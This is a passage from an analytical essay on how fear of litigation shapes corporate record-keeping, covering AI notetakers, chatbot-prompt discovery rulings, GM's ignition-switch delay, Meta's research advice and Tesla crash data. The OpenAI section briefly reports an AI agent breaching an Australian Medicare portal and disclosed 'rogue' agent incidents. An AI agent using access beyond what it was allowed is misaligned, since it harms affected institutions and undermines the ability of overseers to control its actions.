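Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, allows two levels of penalty once a judge finds that the loss was avoidable and the evidence cannot be replaced. If the loss hurt the other side's case, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm. The judge can impose harsher penalties, which include deciding the whole case against the party that lost the evidence, only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of that evidence. Careless deletion does not meet that standard, however much is lost.

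At the first level, plaintiffs have to show what they lost without being able to read it. Penalties can also seem unnecessary when plaintiffs have won on other evidence. Withholding them is fair in the individual case, but it weakens the deterrent against deletion.

Suppose a company deletes its chats and then faces 100 similar lawsuits. It loses 40 because of its emails and other records, and would have lost another 20 if the chats had survived. If judges see no need for a penalty in the first 40, the deterrent has to come from the other 60, and nobody knows which 20 of those the chats would have decided. Letting jurors assume that the deleted chats would have hurt the company would have to change the result in a third of those 60 cases to cancel the company's gain. These numbers are invented, and they leave out legal costs, bad publicity and the effect on the judge. Brinkema said that Google's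 record would make it harder for her to believe the company on questions of intent.

Penalties also come late. Epic sued Google in August 2020, but the court first took up the missing chats in October 2022, and Google kept deleting chats until February 2023. A company that expects such a delay can benefit from deleting records for years before anyone makes it stop.

Still, Google started saving its chats during the fight over sanctions, so legal pressure eventually improved the record, as the opposing hypothesis predicts. But this happened only after plaintiffs had discovered the policy, and the earlier chats were already lost.

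### Records that nobody chose to make

Google employees usually had to take a step to preserve a chat, whereas many AI tools keep a record unless someone stops them. Meson argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that AI records are a new kind of problem, not just more email. People choose to write a memo, but an AI notetaker produces a transcript by default. It may also attribute remarks to the wrong speaker and leave several conflicting records of the same meeting.

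Companies can't solve this by keeping no records, because records often protect them legally. Banks that sell new shares can defend themselves against claims of misleading investors by showing records of their investigation. Since 2021, US regulators have also imposed more than $2 billion in penalties over business messages sent outside official channels. Meson's paradox is that companies need good records to protect themselves while their software produces other records that could be used against them.

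He identifies three dangers. A transcript may contain an aside that the official minutes omit, and a plaintiff can use the difference to suggest that the board knew more than it admitted. Recording a meeting with a lawyer may forfeit privilege. And once a company expects a lawsuit, it may have to preserve all of these files, including ones it never wanted.

Meson proposes "records minimization by design". A company would first decide which version of each record is official and which are disposable. It would then add AI transcripts and prompts to its retention schedule and legal holds, and set its tools to stay out of privileged meetings. The board would check that this system exists but would not review individual AI outputs.

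As an alternative for routine meetings, he also suggests that a named person review the AI's summary and adopt it as the official record, and that the company let the recording expire. This would remove any contradiction between the two, but it would also prevent anyone from finding out later whether the summary was wrong, as happens when hospitals delete AI scribe transcripts. The summary would be a good attribution record, because it would show who approved it, but a poor diagnostic one.

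Meson's test for what is disposable is mainly legal. A transcript could count as disposable under that test and still be the only evidence of why a team trusted a faulty model.

Rule 37(e) gives companies another reason to avoid creating records, because it applies only to records that existed and were lost, and a notetaker that is switched off creates none. A company that switches off such tools before any dispute therefore runs much less legal risk than Google did.

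### Three rulings on AI prompts

Prompts and chatbot answers are discoverable like other electronic records, unless a protection applies. In three rulings in early 2026, federal courts considered whether privilege or work-product protection covers people who use a chatbot to prepare for a legal case. They reached different results, partly because the users were in different situations.

*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) was the first written opinion to deny protection. Bradley Heppner, an executive, was accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home.

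Heppner said he had put information from his lawyers into Claude and later shared the resulting documents with them. Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Sharing the documents with a lawyer afterwards could not make them privileged.

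Work-product protection failed because Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, and in Rakoff's view the protection exists mainly to shield a lawyer's thinking. Rakoff suggested the privilege analysis might have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, because the chatbot might then have counted as something like the lawyer's agent.

In the other two cases, people without lawyers sued their former employers. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected the employer's attempt to obtain everything about Sohyon Warner's use of AI, which Jones Walker explains included her prompts, the chatbot's answers and activity logs. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes the judge's remark that AI programs "are tools, not persons". Work-product protection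 normally ends when someone discloses material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports that the judge did not think using ChatGPT counted as such a disclosure.

Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, also protected a worker's use of AI. The judge distinguished the case from Heppner's because the federal rules for civil cases protect material prepared by "a party", not only by a lawyer. A person without a lawyer also acts as both party and lawyer, so no separate lawyer could have directed the work. Nearly all electronic communication passes through another company's system, but email users have not given up all privacy as a result.

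The protection did not cover the name of the AI tool Archie Morgan had used with his former employer's confidential files. He had to disclose it because he had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy. The judge also barred him from putting such files into standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar tools.

ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026) describes a June ruling in which the Texas Business Court extended protection to a company executive's conversations with ChatGPT about his own case, but required him to identify every document from the other side that he had given the chatbot. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) adds that the court ordered him to hand over the pages of the conversations that did not qualify as work product.

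These rulings do not protect most of the prompts that would help explain an AI failure. An engineer who asks a chatbot to adjust an alert during routine work is not seeking legal advice or preparing for a lawsuit, so neither kind of protection would normally cover that conversation, whichever judge heard the case.

The rulings matter more after something has gone wrong. An engineer who asks a chatbot why the alert failed, without involving a lawyer, might be creating a document that the patient's side can read. Rakoff's reasoning gives the company an incentive to have its lawyers direct the work, as they do in breach investigations. Jones Walker notes that the courts had not yet ruled on a company using a business AI service at its lawyers' direction, so a company that does this could still lose the protection.

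Fear of discovery could also affect what people ask. Dominguez Braswell noted that chatbots encourage candid disclosure. An engineer might decide not to type "could this setting kill someone?" if the question could appear in court, and no log would show that decision.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and feared that users who had obtained articles this way would be especially likely to delete those chats.

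OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The general duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

The parties then disputed how much OpenAI had to produce from a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on January 5, 2026. Rakoff later quoted Stein's ruling to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to a platform and that the platform "retains in the normal course of its business".

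A large sample like this can help diagnose a fault as well as settle a claim. If a chatbot reproduces a copyrighted article in one of every million conversations, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples. Searching for known complaints would show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The sample may still underestimate the rate, because it can't include conversations that users deleted and OpenAI erased before the preservation order.

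The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, or to customers using OpenAI's software interface under a zero-retention agreement. Under such an agreement, the AI company does not store prompts or answers. Business customers could see from these exemptions which records a court was less likely to reach, so a company that wanted to keep its prompts out of other people's lawsuits had a good reason to buy one of these services.

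### Privacy or fear of discovery

Avoiding discovery may not be companies' main reason for buying zero-retention services. Prompts can contain patients' details, trade secrets or customers' complaints, and a company may not want an AI provider to hold them. V2X, Morgan's former employer, asked the court to allow AI use with its confidential files only if the user could delete them from the system afterwards. Morgan proposed banning tools whose providers could train on the files or let their staff review them. In that dispute, deletion was a way to protect information that both sides already had.

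Plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit against the transcription company Otter.ai argue that recording people without everyone's consent violates wiretap laws. A company might therefore switch off its AI notetakers even if nobody could ever demand the transcripts.

Advice to companies, however, does mention discovery openly. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Meson warns that an AI provider's promise not to train on prompts differs from a promise not to retain them, and that "only the second shrinks the discoverable record". He also says that turning notetakers off in privileged meetings is now the American Bar Association's position and increasingly standard advice from law firms. He doesn't say how many companies do this, and the advice alone can't show why a particular company chose its settings.

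What a company deletes can help show whether it is protecting privacy or avoiding lawsuits. A company that mainly wants to protect privacy would probably be most careful with medical, personnel and customer information, while one that fears lawsuits might also stop recording board meetings and safety reviews that contain little personal information. Google employees turned chat history off when discussing subjects that included competition and legal risk, and privacy does not explain that choice well.

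It would also help to know whether customers with zero-retention agreements keep their own logs. A hospital that distrusts an AI provider could store prompts securely on its own system. If it keeps no copy anywhere, a desire for privacy from the provider explains the missing logs less fully, though cost or neglect might still be the reason.

Researchers could test this with data from AI companies, which know when customers change their settings. If deletion increased among American customers after the Heppner ruling, but not to a similar degree in countries where discovery is much narrower, that would suggest that fear of lawsuits had an effect. The researchers would need to account for new privacy rules and changes to AI companies' default settings at the same time.

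### What these settings remove

Suppose the hospital had changed its sepsis alert eight months before the alert failed. An analyst gave a chatbot some alert data and asked how long to silence repeat alerts. The chatbot recommended eight hours, and a committee approved this at a meeting with an AI notetaker. After a patient is harmed, each of the following settings would leave a different gap in the record of that decision.

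| Setting | What is missing | What an investigator might not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notetaker off | The committee's discussion | Whether anyone had warned that eight hours was too long |
| Recording deleted once the minutes are approved | The words behind the summary | Whether the AI had left out an objection |
| Zero retention, with no copy at the hospital | The prompt, the data and the answer | Whether the analyst supplied bad data or the chatbot gave bad advice |
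| Staff chats deleted after 24 hours | Informal complaints | Whether nurses had told the analyst that alerts were missing |

The minutes would still show who had approved the eight hours. If the chatbot's answer had been wrong, the committee could be blamed for advice that nobody could still examine. Asking the chatbot again would not solve this, because it might answer differently and the provider might have replaced the model.

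A short retention period can do almost as much damage as keeping nothing. Suppose that each month, 11% of the remaining undiscovered faults of this kind are found, so that about half are known within six months. If the hospital deletes prompts after 30 days, it will have lost the relevant prompt before the fault is found in 89% of cases. As with scribe recordings, a legal hold would usually come too late.

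The hospital could avoid this without keeping every transcript. It could save the prompts and answers that led to a change in a clinical system, along with the data and the model version, and let recordings of ordinary meetings expire. It could store these files on its own servers while the AI provider kept nothing. Meson's first step would allow it to make them the official record of the change. But a log kept as part of ordinary work would probably be neither privileged nor work product, so the hospital's lawyers might still advise against keeping one.

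## Safety findings and escalation at General Motors, Meta and OpenAI

Google steered sensitive conversations into chats that would not be kept. General Motors (GM) trained employees to use milder words for safety problems, and some stopped taking notes at safety meetings. GM also took more than a decade to recall cars with a dangerous ignition switch, and paid compensation for 124 deaths.

In March 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He told a Senate subcommittee that his law firm had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). His report is therefore one of the most detailed accounts of how a company's safety warnings got lost.

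### A switch that disabled the airbags

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other small cars turned too easily. A pothole, a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then shut off, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

Engineers who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not know about the airbags and treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience. GM staff understood that cost should not matter for safety problems, but fixes for convenience problems had to justify their cost, and the engineers rejected several because there was "no acceptable business case". One repair would have cost 57 cents, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

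Raymond DeGiorgio, a GM engineer, had approved the original switch although it fell below the company's own specification. In 2006 he authorized a stronger one without changing the part number. The parts records therefore suggested that old and new cars had the same switch, and for years investigators could not understand why the accident data changed so sharply after the 2007 models. DeGiorgio later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch.

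In 2013, an investigator for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt found the cause of the airbag failures by taking two ignition switches apart and comparing them. Representative Tim Murphy described the discovery at a hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). GM had not made this comparison in more than seven years of looking into the failures, and it took another ten months after the discovery to recall the car.

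The part number was the most important diagnostic record in the case, as the model version would be for a failed sepsis alert. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, point out that changing the number would have required GM to notify the regulator. DeGiorgio may therefore have kept the old number to avoid scrutiny, but nobody has shown that this was his motive.

### Meetings without notes

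Some GM employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. No witness could name a lawyer who had given that instruction, no lawyer admitted giving it, and the investigators found no document containing it. Valukas called it an "urban myth" that employees had passed to one another over the years. For many meetings, GM had no clear record of who attended or what they decided.

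A lawyer who had given such advice might well deny it, but a formal policy would probably have left some trace in 41 million documents. Staff's belief in the instruction changed the record whether or not anyone gave it. If staff can stop taking notes because of an instruction that nobody gave, a new law protecting their notes might not persuade them to start again unless someone told them about it and they believed it.

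In a 2008 training, GM told employees to "write smart" and avoid "judgmental adjectives and speculation". They were to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". They were also told not to write "This is a safety and security issue" or "rolling sarcophagus", though the trainer meant the second example as a joke. The liability motive is clear because the training explained why wording mattered by showing how a plaintiff's lawyer had used a memo by a senior manager at another carmaker in a lawsuit.

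Some of this advice was reasonable, since an engineer who has not yet found the cause of a fault should be careful about calling it a defect. But the approved phrases could also hide a danger. GM had designed the airbags to stay off when the key was in the accessory position, so in these crashes they did perform to design. An engineer who followed the list literally would have had trouble describing the problem.

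The training came too late to explain the decisions of 2004 to 2006, but GM was already choosing its words carefully. CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes a December 2005 service bulletin that went to dealers and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A draft warned that the cars could "stall", but GM's product investigators removed the word. The published version warned instead that drivers might "inadvertently turn off the ignition".

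The manager who drafted the bulletin explained that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest that GM should recall the car. Other employees confirmed that they worried about attracting NHTSA's attention. GM deliberately softened a safety document, but it did so out of fear of a regulator and an expensive recall. Lawsuits might have added to that fear, although neither explanation mentions them.

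GM had earlier reasons to worry about what its engineers wrote. In a 1973 memo, a junior engineer, Edward Ivey, estimated that deaths in fuel-tank fires cost the company $2.40 per car. He assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each, and added that it was impossible to put a value on human life. The memo later became central to lawsuits over burns, including the Malibu case that Viscusi described.

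In 1981 a GM lawyer who had found the memo wrote in a note that Ivey was not someone the company would ever want plaintiffs to identify. For years GM argued in court that Ivey had expressed only a personal view. It lost that defence in 1998, when the lawyer's note came out during discovery in Florida and made the memo more damaging. This history makes GM's later caution easier to understand, but it does not prove that the 2008 training grew out of it.

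### Where the warnings stopped

Information about the switch reached many people at GM, and when it went no further, the reasons were usually ordinary. Fear of written records therefore cannot explain most of the delay.

| When | Who had a chance to act | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | Two committees, which heard proposed solutions | Neither took action |
| 2007 | An engineer assigned to track airbag failures | Nobody gave the engineer GM's earlier work on stalling |
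| 2007 | Anyone who read a police report in GM's files that linked the switch to the airbags | Lawyers and engineers working on airbag cases did not learn of it until 2014 |
| 2009 | One of Mary Barra's predecessors as chief executive | The presentation covered warranty costs and left out airbags, accidents and deaths |
| 2011 | An engineer searching a database of accident reports | The engineer searched it incorrectly and missed deaths in other models |
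| 2012 | Three senior managers whom GM brought in to speed up the investigation | They held more meetings and referred the matter to more committees |
| Summer 2013 | Senior lawyers, after a warning about punitive damages | They did not tell the general counsel |

GM's committees rarely kept minutes, and investigators often struggled to identify their members. Employees called one resulting behaviour the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at one another to show who was responsible. They called another the "GM nod", in which everyone agreed to a plan and then left the room with no intention of carrying it out.

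Staff cuts also left engineers overworked. In a 2013 staff survey, some employees described reluctance to raise concerns, and a few mentioned fear of retaliation, although their comments did not concern safety. Valukas heard about supervisors who warned employees to "never put the company at risk". That could refer to lawsuits, or equally to sales, a launch date or the supervisor's own position.

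The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that fear of liability makes companies act. GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury might award punitive damages because the company had "essentially" done nothing for nine years. The lawyers who received the warning were well placed to understand the legal danger, but they did not pass the warning on to their superiors. GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, said he first heard of the defect in February 2014. In *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*, he said some of the company's lawyers "didn't do their jobs".

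Poor organization seems to have been the main cause of the delay, and fear of liability probably made it harder to correct. An engineer who does not know how the airbags work cannot write a warning about them, even when it is legally safe to do so. But the committees had hardly any good minutes, and the person who took over the airbag question in 2007 might have found the connection if there had been good minutes from 2004.

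This conclusion depends on an investigation GM paid for. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called the report a "whitewash". The group complained that Valukas had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to the regulator, and had interviewed nobody about why the company chose the weaker of two switch designs in 2001. Murphy asked whether GM's lawyers had deliberately withheld information during earlier lawsuits, a question the report had not answered.

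These objections have some merit, because a company facing lawsuits may prefer a finding of incompetence to one of concealment. They apply less to the evidence about notes and wording, which embarrassed GM and gave its opponents material to use in court.

### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

GM employees believed there was an instruction, but nobody could trace it to a lawyer. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, researchers described their lawyers' advice in messages to one another. The District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to teenagers in October 2023, under the District's consumer protection law, and then obtained some of these messages. Meta asked for four documents back, arguing that attorney-client privilege protected them.

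Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately before ruling and describes them in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025). In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable. The stated reason was that government investigators could use the material. Another document concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign mental health research because of litigation risk.

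The remaining document was about a presentation the researchers had planned to give Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Advice about that presentation could have affected what the people with the authority to change the product learned. Williams noted that across the four documents, the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their work.

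The Meta researchers' messages are stronger evidence of a liability motive than GM's missing notes. The researchers wrote them between November 2022 and July 2023, while Meta was already facing a large group of related federal lawsuits, and gave legal risk as the reason for the lawyers' advice. They were reporting what lawyers had told them, so they could have misunderstood or exaggerated, but Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the messages in court.

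### The crime-fraud exception

Courts protect conversations with lawyers so that clients will speak openly and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. That reason doesn't apply when a client wants the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud, so the crime-fraud exception lets the other side see those communications.

In the District of Columbia, the side seeking the documents must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer to get help with a crime or fraud and misused the lawyer's services. Probable cause means that a reasonable person would believe this on the available evidence, which is a much lower standard than proof at trial. The crime-fraud exception can also cover other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system".

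Williams relied on that broader wording and based her decision entirely on the exception. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability in the federal lawsuits. She rejected the District's other arguments, including a claim that Meta had given up privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company had buried unwelcome research.

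Williams limited her finding in a footnote, writing that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to engage in a crime, fraud or misconduct. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), a Meta spokesperson called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

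Most of the problem could remain even if that denial is true. Suppose a survey finds that younger teenagers see harmful content twice as often as older ones. If a lawyer has the comparison removed from the slides, the survey data will still exist, but the executives may never hear about the difference. The lawyer could also have the survey redesigned so that it doesn't ask about age, and then it wouldn't produce the finding at all.

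Lawyers can also have proper reasons to edit research, such as when a researcher has described a correlation as proof of harm or a quotation could identify a child. An investigator could distinguish these edits from defensive ones by comparing the draft, the lawyer's comments and the final version with the data, to see whether an edit corrected an error or removed an accurate but damaging result.

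A broad exception could also leave less evidence of how lawyers shaped the research. Companies routinely ask lawyers how to reduce their liability, and much of the advice concerns what to write. If that advice can lose its protection, lawyers may give it by phone, as many who handle cyber breaches already do. Without any exception, however, the four documents would have stayed secret.

Other courts have not settled the question. In January 2026, a federal judge in California said that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's decision before the case ended, but the court refused in July 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, the judges found no "clear and indisputable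 error". Courts reserve such early intervention for obvious mistakes, so the refusal did not mean that the judges agreed with Williams.

### What former researchers have said

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had suppressed evidence that its virtual reality products harmed children. Sattizahn said that after researchers in Germany heard about children receiving sexual demands, Meta told them to erase the evidence. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved many studies of young people's safety.

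The allegation of erasure goes further than the advice in the four documents, and it contradicts any general claim that Meta's research survived intact. But Meta was responding to the District's case when it made its statement about deletion, and Sattizahn was describing different research, so neither account shows whether the other is true.

The District argued that the researchers in the four documents contradicted their own messages when its lawyers questioned them under oath. Williams did not decide whether they had. If they did, they may have been more candid with colleagues than under oath, or they may have complained at work in terms they would not defend later. The messages at least have the advantage that nobody wrote them for a court.

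More testimony may help. *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a federal judge in California refused to stop a former researcher from sharing information that Meta considered privileged. Meta described the researcher as disgruntled, and people who leave unhappily may remember events in the worst light. Current employees may describe events too favorably because they fear losing their jobs.

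### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

At GM and Meta, the main question was whether a concern reached senior people inside the company. Three disputes at OpenAI are about what the company told outsiders.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

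Fear of liability may explain the delay, since a company that reports a breach gives the affected government evidence against it. But a delay of about three months would also make sense if OpenAI noticed the breach late, took a long time to work out what the agent had done, or did not know whom to tell. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right. An investigator would need to know when a monitor or employee first flagged the agent's actions, when someone identified the portal, and who then decided to wait. Fear of liability would be a good explanation if the company understood the breach in June and its lawyers advised silence, but a poor one if nobody reviewed the agent's log until September.

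OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about other failures. By mid-October it had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These disclosures are evidence against a general policy of hiding anything a plaintiff could use. However, a company chooses which cases to publish and how to describe them, and a report published months later is of limited use to someone whose system the agent has entered.

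GM had less freedom over when to report. US law required it to tell the regulator about a safety defect within five working days, and NHTSA (2014) imposed a $35 million penalty because it had not. A company's motive matters less when the deadline is fixed, so the regulator did not have to prove that GM had kept quiet for fear of lawsuits. People can still dispute when the five days began, and GM's engineers had put off that start for years by classifying the stalling as a convenience problem.

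### The dismissed safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

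The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it something company policy does not allow, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. It would help to compare the three cases with how OpenAI treated employees who shared equally sensitive information for other purposes. If those employees received only a warning, the company's explanation would look much weaker.

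The researchers accused OpenAI of protecting its interests, which might include its legal interests, but they might equally have meant its reputation or its competition with other AI companies. Their account suggests retaliation for safety work, while a fear of lawsuits is only a possibility.

Whatever the true motive, an employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator may decide to say less, just as GM's engineers stopped taking notes because of an instruction that nobody could trace. Clinical staff who hesitate to file incident reports often fear discipline more than lawsuits. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by stating exactly what employees may tell an evaluator and who can approve other disclosures. If the rules were already that clear, publishing them would support its account.

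### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI also faces lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not report it to the police. After the shooting, it said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

The plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI knew enough to warn someone. The ban is relevant because it shows that the company had noticed the account's activity and judged it serious enough to close the account. But the ban does not show what the staff expected to happen next. To determine that, a court would need the conversations, the reasons for the ban, and any discussion of whether to call the police.

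Hindsight will affect how people read those records, as it does with fetal heart traces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts over violent content in a year and that five of the users later attack someone. If it reported all 10,000, the police would investigate 1,999 other people for every attacker. A good reviewer could narrow the group considerably. Still, a company could set a high threshold for reporting out of concern for users' privacy and police time, so the failure to report is not by itself evidence that it feared liability.

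Fear of liability could push reporting in either direction, since a company that worries about claims from victims has a reason to report more accounts, while one that worries about claims from wrongly reported users has a reason to report fewer. The most worrying possibility for the record is that a company learns to review accounts less closely. If a detailed review can later prove that the company knew about a danger, a quick automatic ban with no written reasons may seem safer. The company would then have a record of who closed the account, but almost nothing to help it learn why its reviewers missed the danger.

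### Whether a written warning speeds action

GM's experience suggests that putting a danger in writing is not enough to make a company act. In 2005 an employee drove over a pothole at 45 miles an hour and the car shut off, forcing the driver behind to swerve. The employee emailed several engineers and managers about "a serious safety problem" and added, "I'm thinking big recall." The recall came nine years later. The email was frank and specific, but it made no one person responsible for responding.

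Litigation did help to find the cause, because a grieving family's expert compared the switches. Public exposure then had a much faster effect. By mid-June 2014, GM had announced 39 recalls that year and promised to work quickly through a backlog of potential ones. Congress, prosecutors and the press were also putting pressure on GM, so it is impossible to say how much of this was due to lawsuits. But GM's response fits the opposing hypothesis that exposure improves behaviour, at least once the exposure has happened.

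The same exposure can lead employees to write less. Both effects can occur together, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 engineers each notice a different fault. At first, 60 write a warning and 40 only mention the fault aloud. Managers act on half of the written warnings and a fifth of the spoken ones, so they deal with 30 + 8 = 38 faults.

After a costly lawsuit, managers take written warnings more seriously and act on 80% of them, but only 20 engineers are now willing to write one. Managers fix 16 faults from the written warnings and 16 from the 80 spoken ones, for a total of 32, which is fewer than before the lawsuit. The company would fix more faults than before only if more than 30 engineers still put their warnings in writing.

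A company could try to get the benefit without the loss by requiring a named manager to answer every written safety warning within a fixed time. The 2005 email would then have needed a reply, and writing one might have forced someone to ask what happened to the airbags. But the manager's name would also be on the record, giving the manager a new reason to suggest that the engineer discuss the warning in person before writing it down.

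## Tesla crash data in the Benavides trial

At GM, a safety warning entered the files only if an employee chose to write it down. A Tesla instead records a crash automatically and sends the data to the company within minutes, so nobody at the scene can soften or omit it. But after a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, the police and the victims' lawyers spent years without the most detailed part of the data, which Tesla had on its servers.

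On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car within its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured. Her family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022.

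### What the car recorded

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts both sides agreed on before trial. On roads like this one, Autopilot's cruise control kept to 45 mph. McGee reached 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, which suspended the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that cruise control would not brake.

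While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency brakes came on, although both could work at up to 90 mph. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert, but the car recorded no reason for the shutoff.

The log also showed that McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20% of the way down, which leaves Autopilot on. In a more recent Texas case, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The two crashes would look the same in a log that recorded only "driver override".

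The plaintiffs' team later used the data to make an annotated video of what the car detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the video showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. The plaintiffs also told the court that radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so it would travel those distances in roughly 1.9 seconds for the vehicle, 1.3 seconds for the pedestrian and at least 3.8 seconds for the radar detection.

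| Event | Distance | Time at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the junction | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
| The video shows a vehicle detected | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot switched off | 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| The video shows a pedestrian detected | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

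A car braking hard on a dry road from that speed would stop in about 160 feet. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to a warning would travel another 136 feet first, for a total of nearly 300 feet. By this rough calculation, a warning at 170 feet would have come too late for McGee to avoid the Tahoe, though he might have hit it more slowly. A warning at 350 feet could have prevented the crash. But McGee would have had plenty of room to stop without any warning if he had been looking at the road.

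### How the data left the car

After a crash, the car's computer packs video and other data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla's system indexes the snapshot under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer. It then unpacks the file and stores the contents under a second ID, which identifies the trip.

The crash happened at 9:14 p.m. Tesla's servers received the snapshot at 9:16 p.m. Florida time, according to access logs described in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). The servers confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, which marked the file for deletion but left its contents on the chip until something overwrote them.

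According to court testimony, this was standard practice for Teslas after such crashes. A routine that runs within minutes of every such crash cannot be a response to a particular lawsuit, and it may exist only to free up storage. But it left Tesla, a likely defendant, with the only copy that anyone could easily open.

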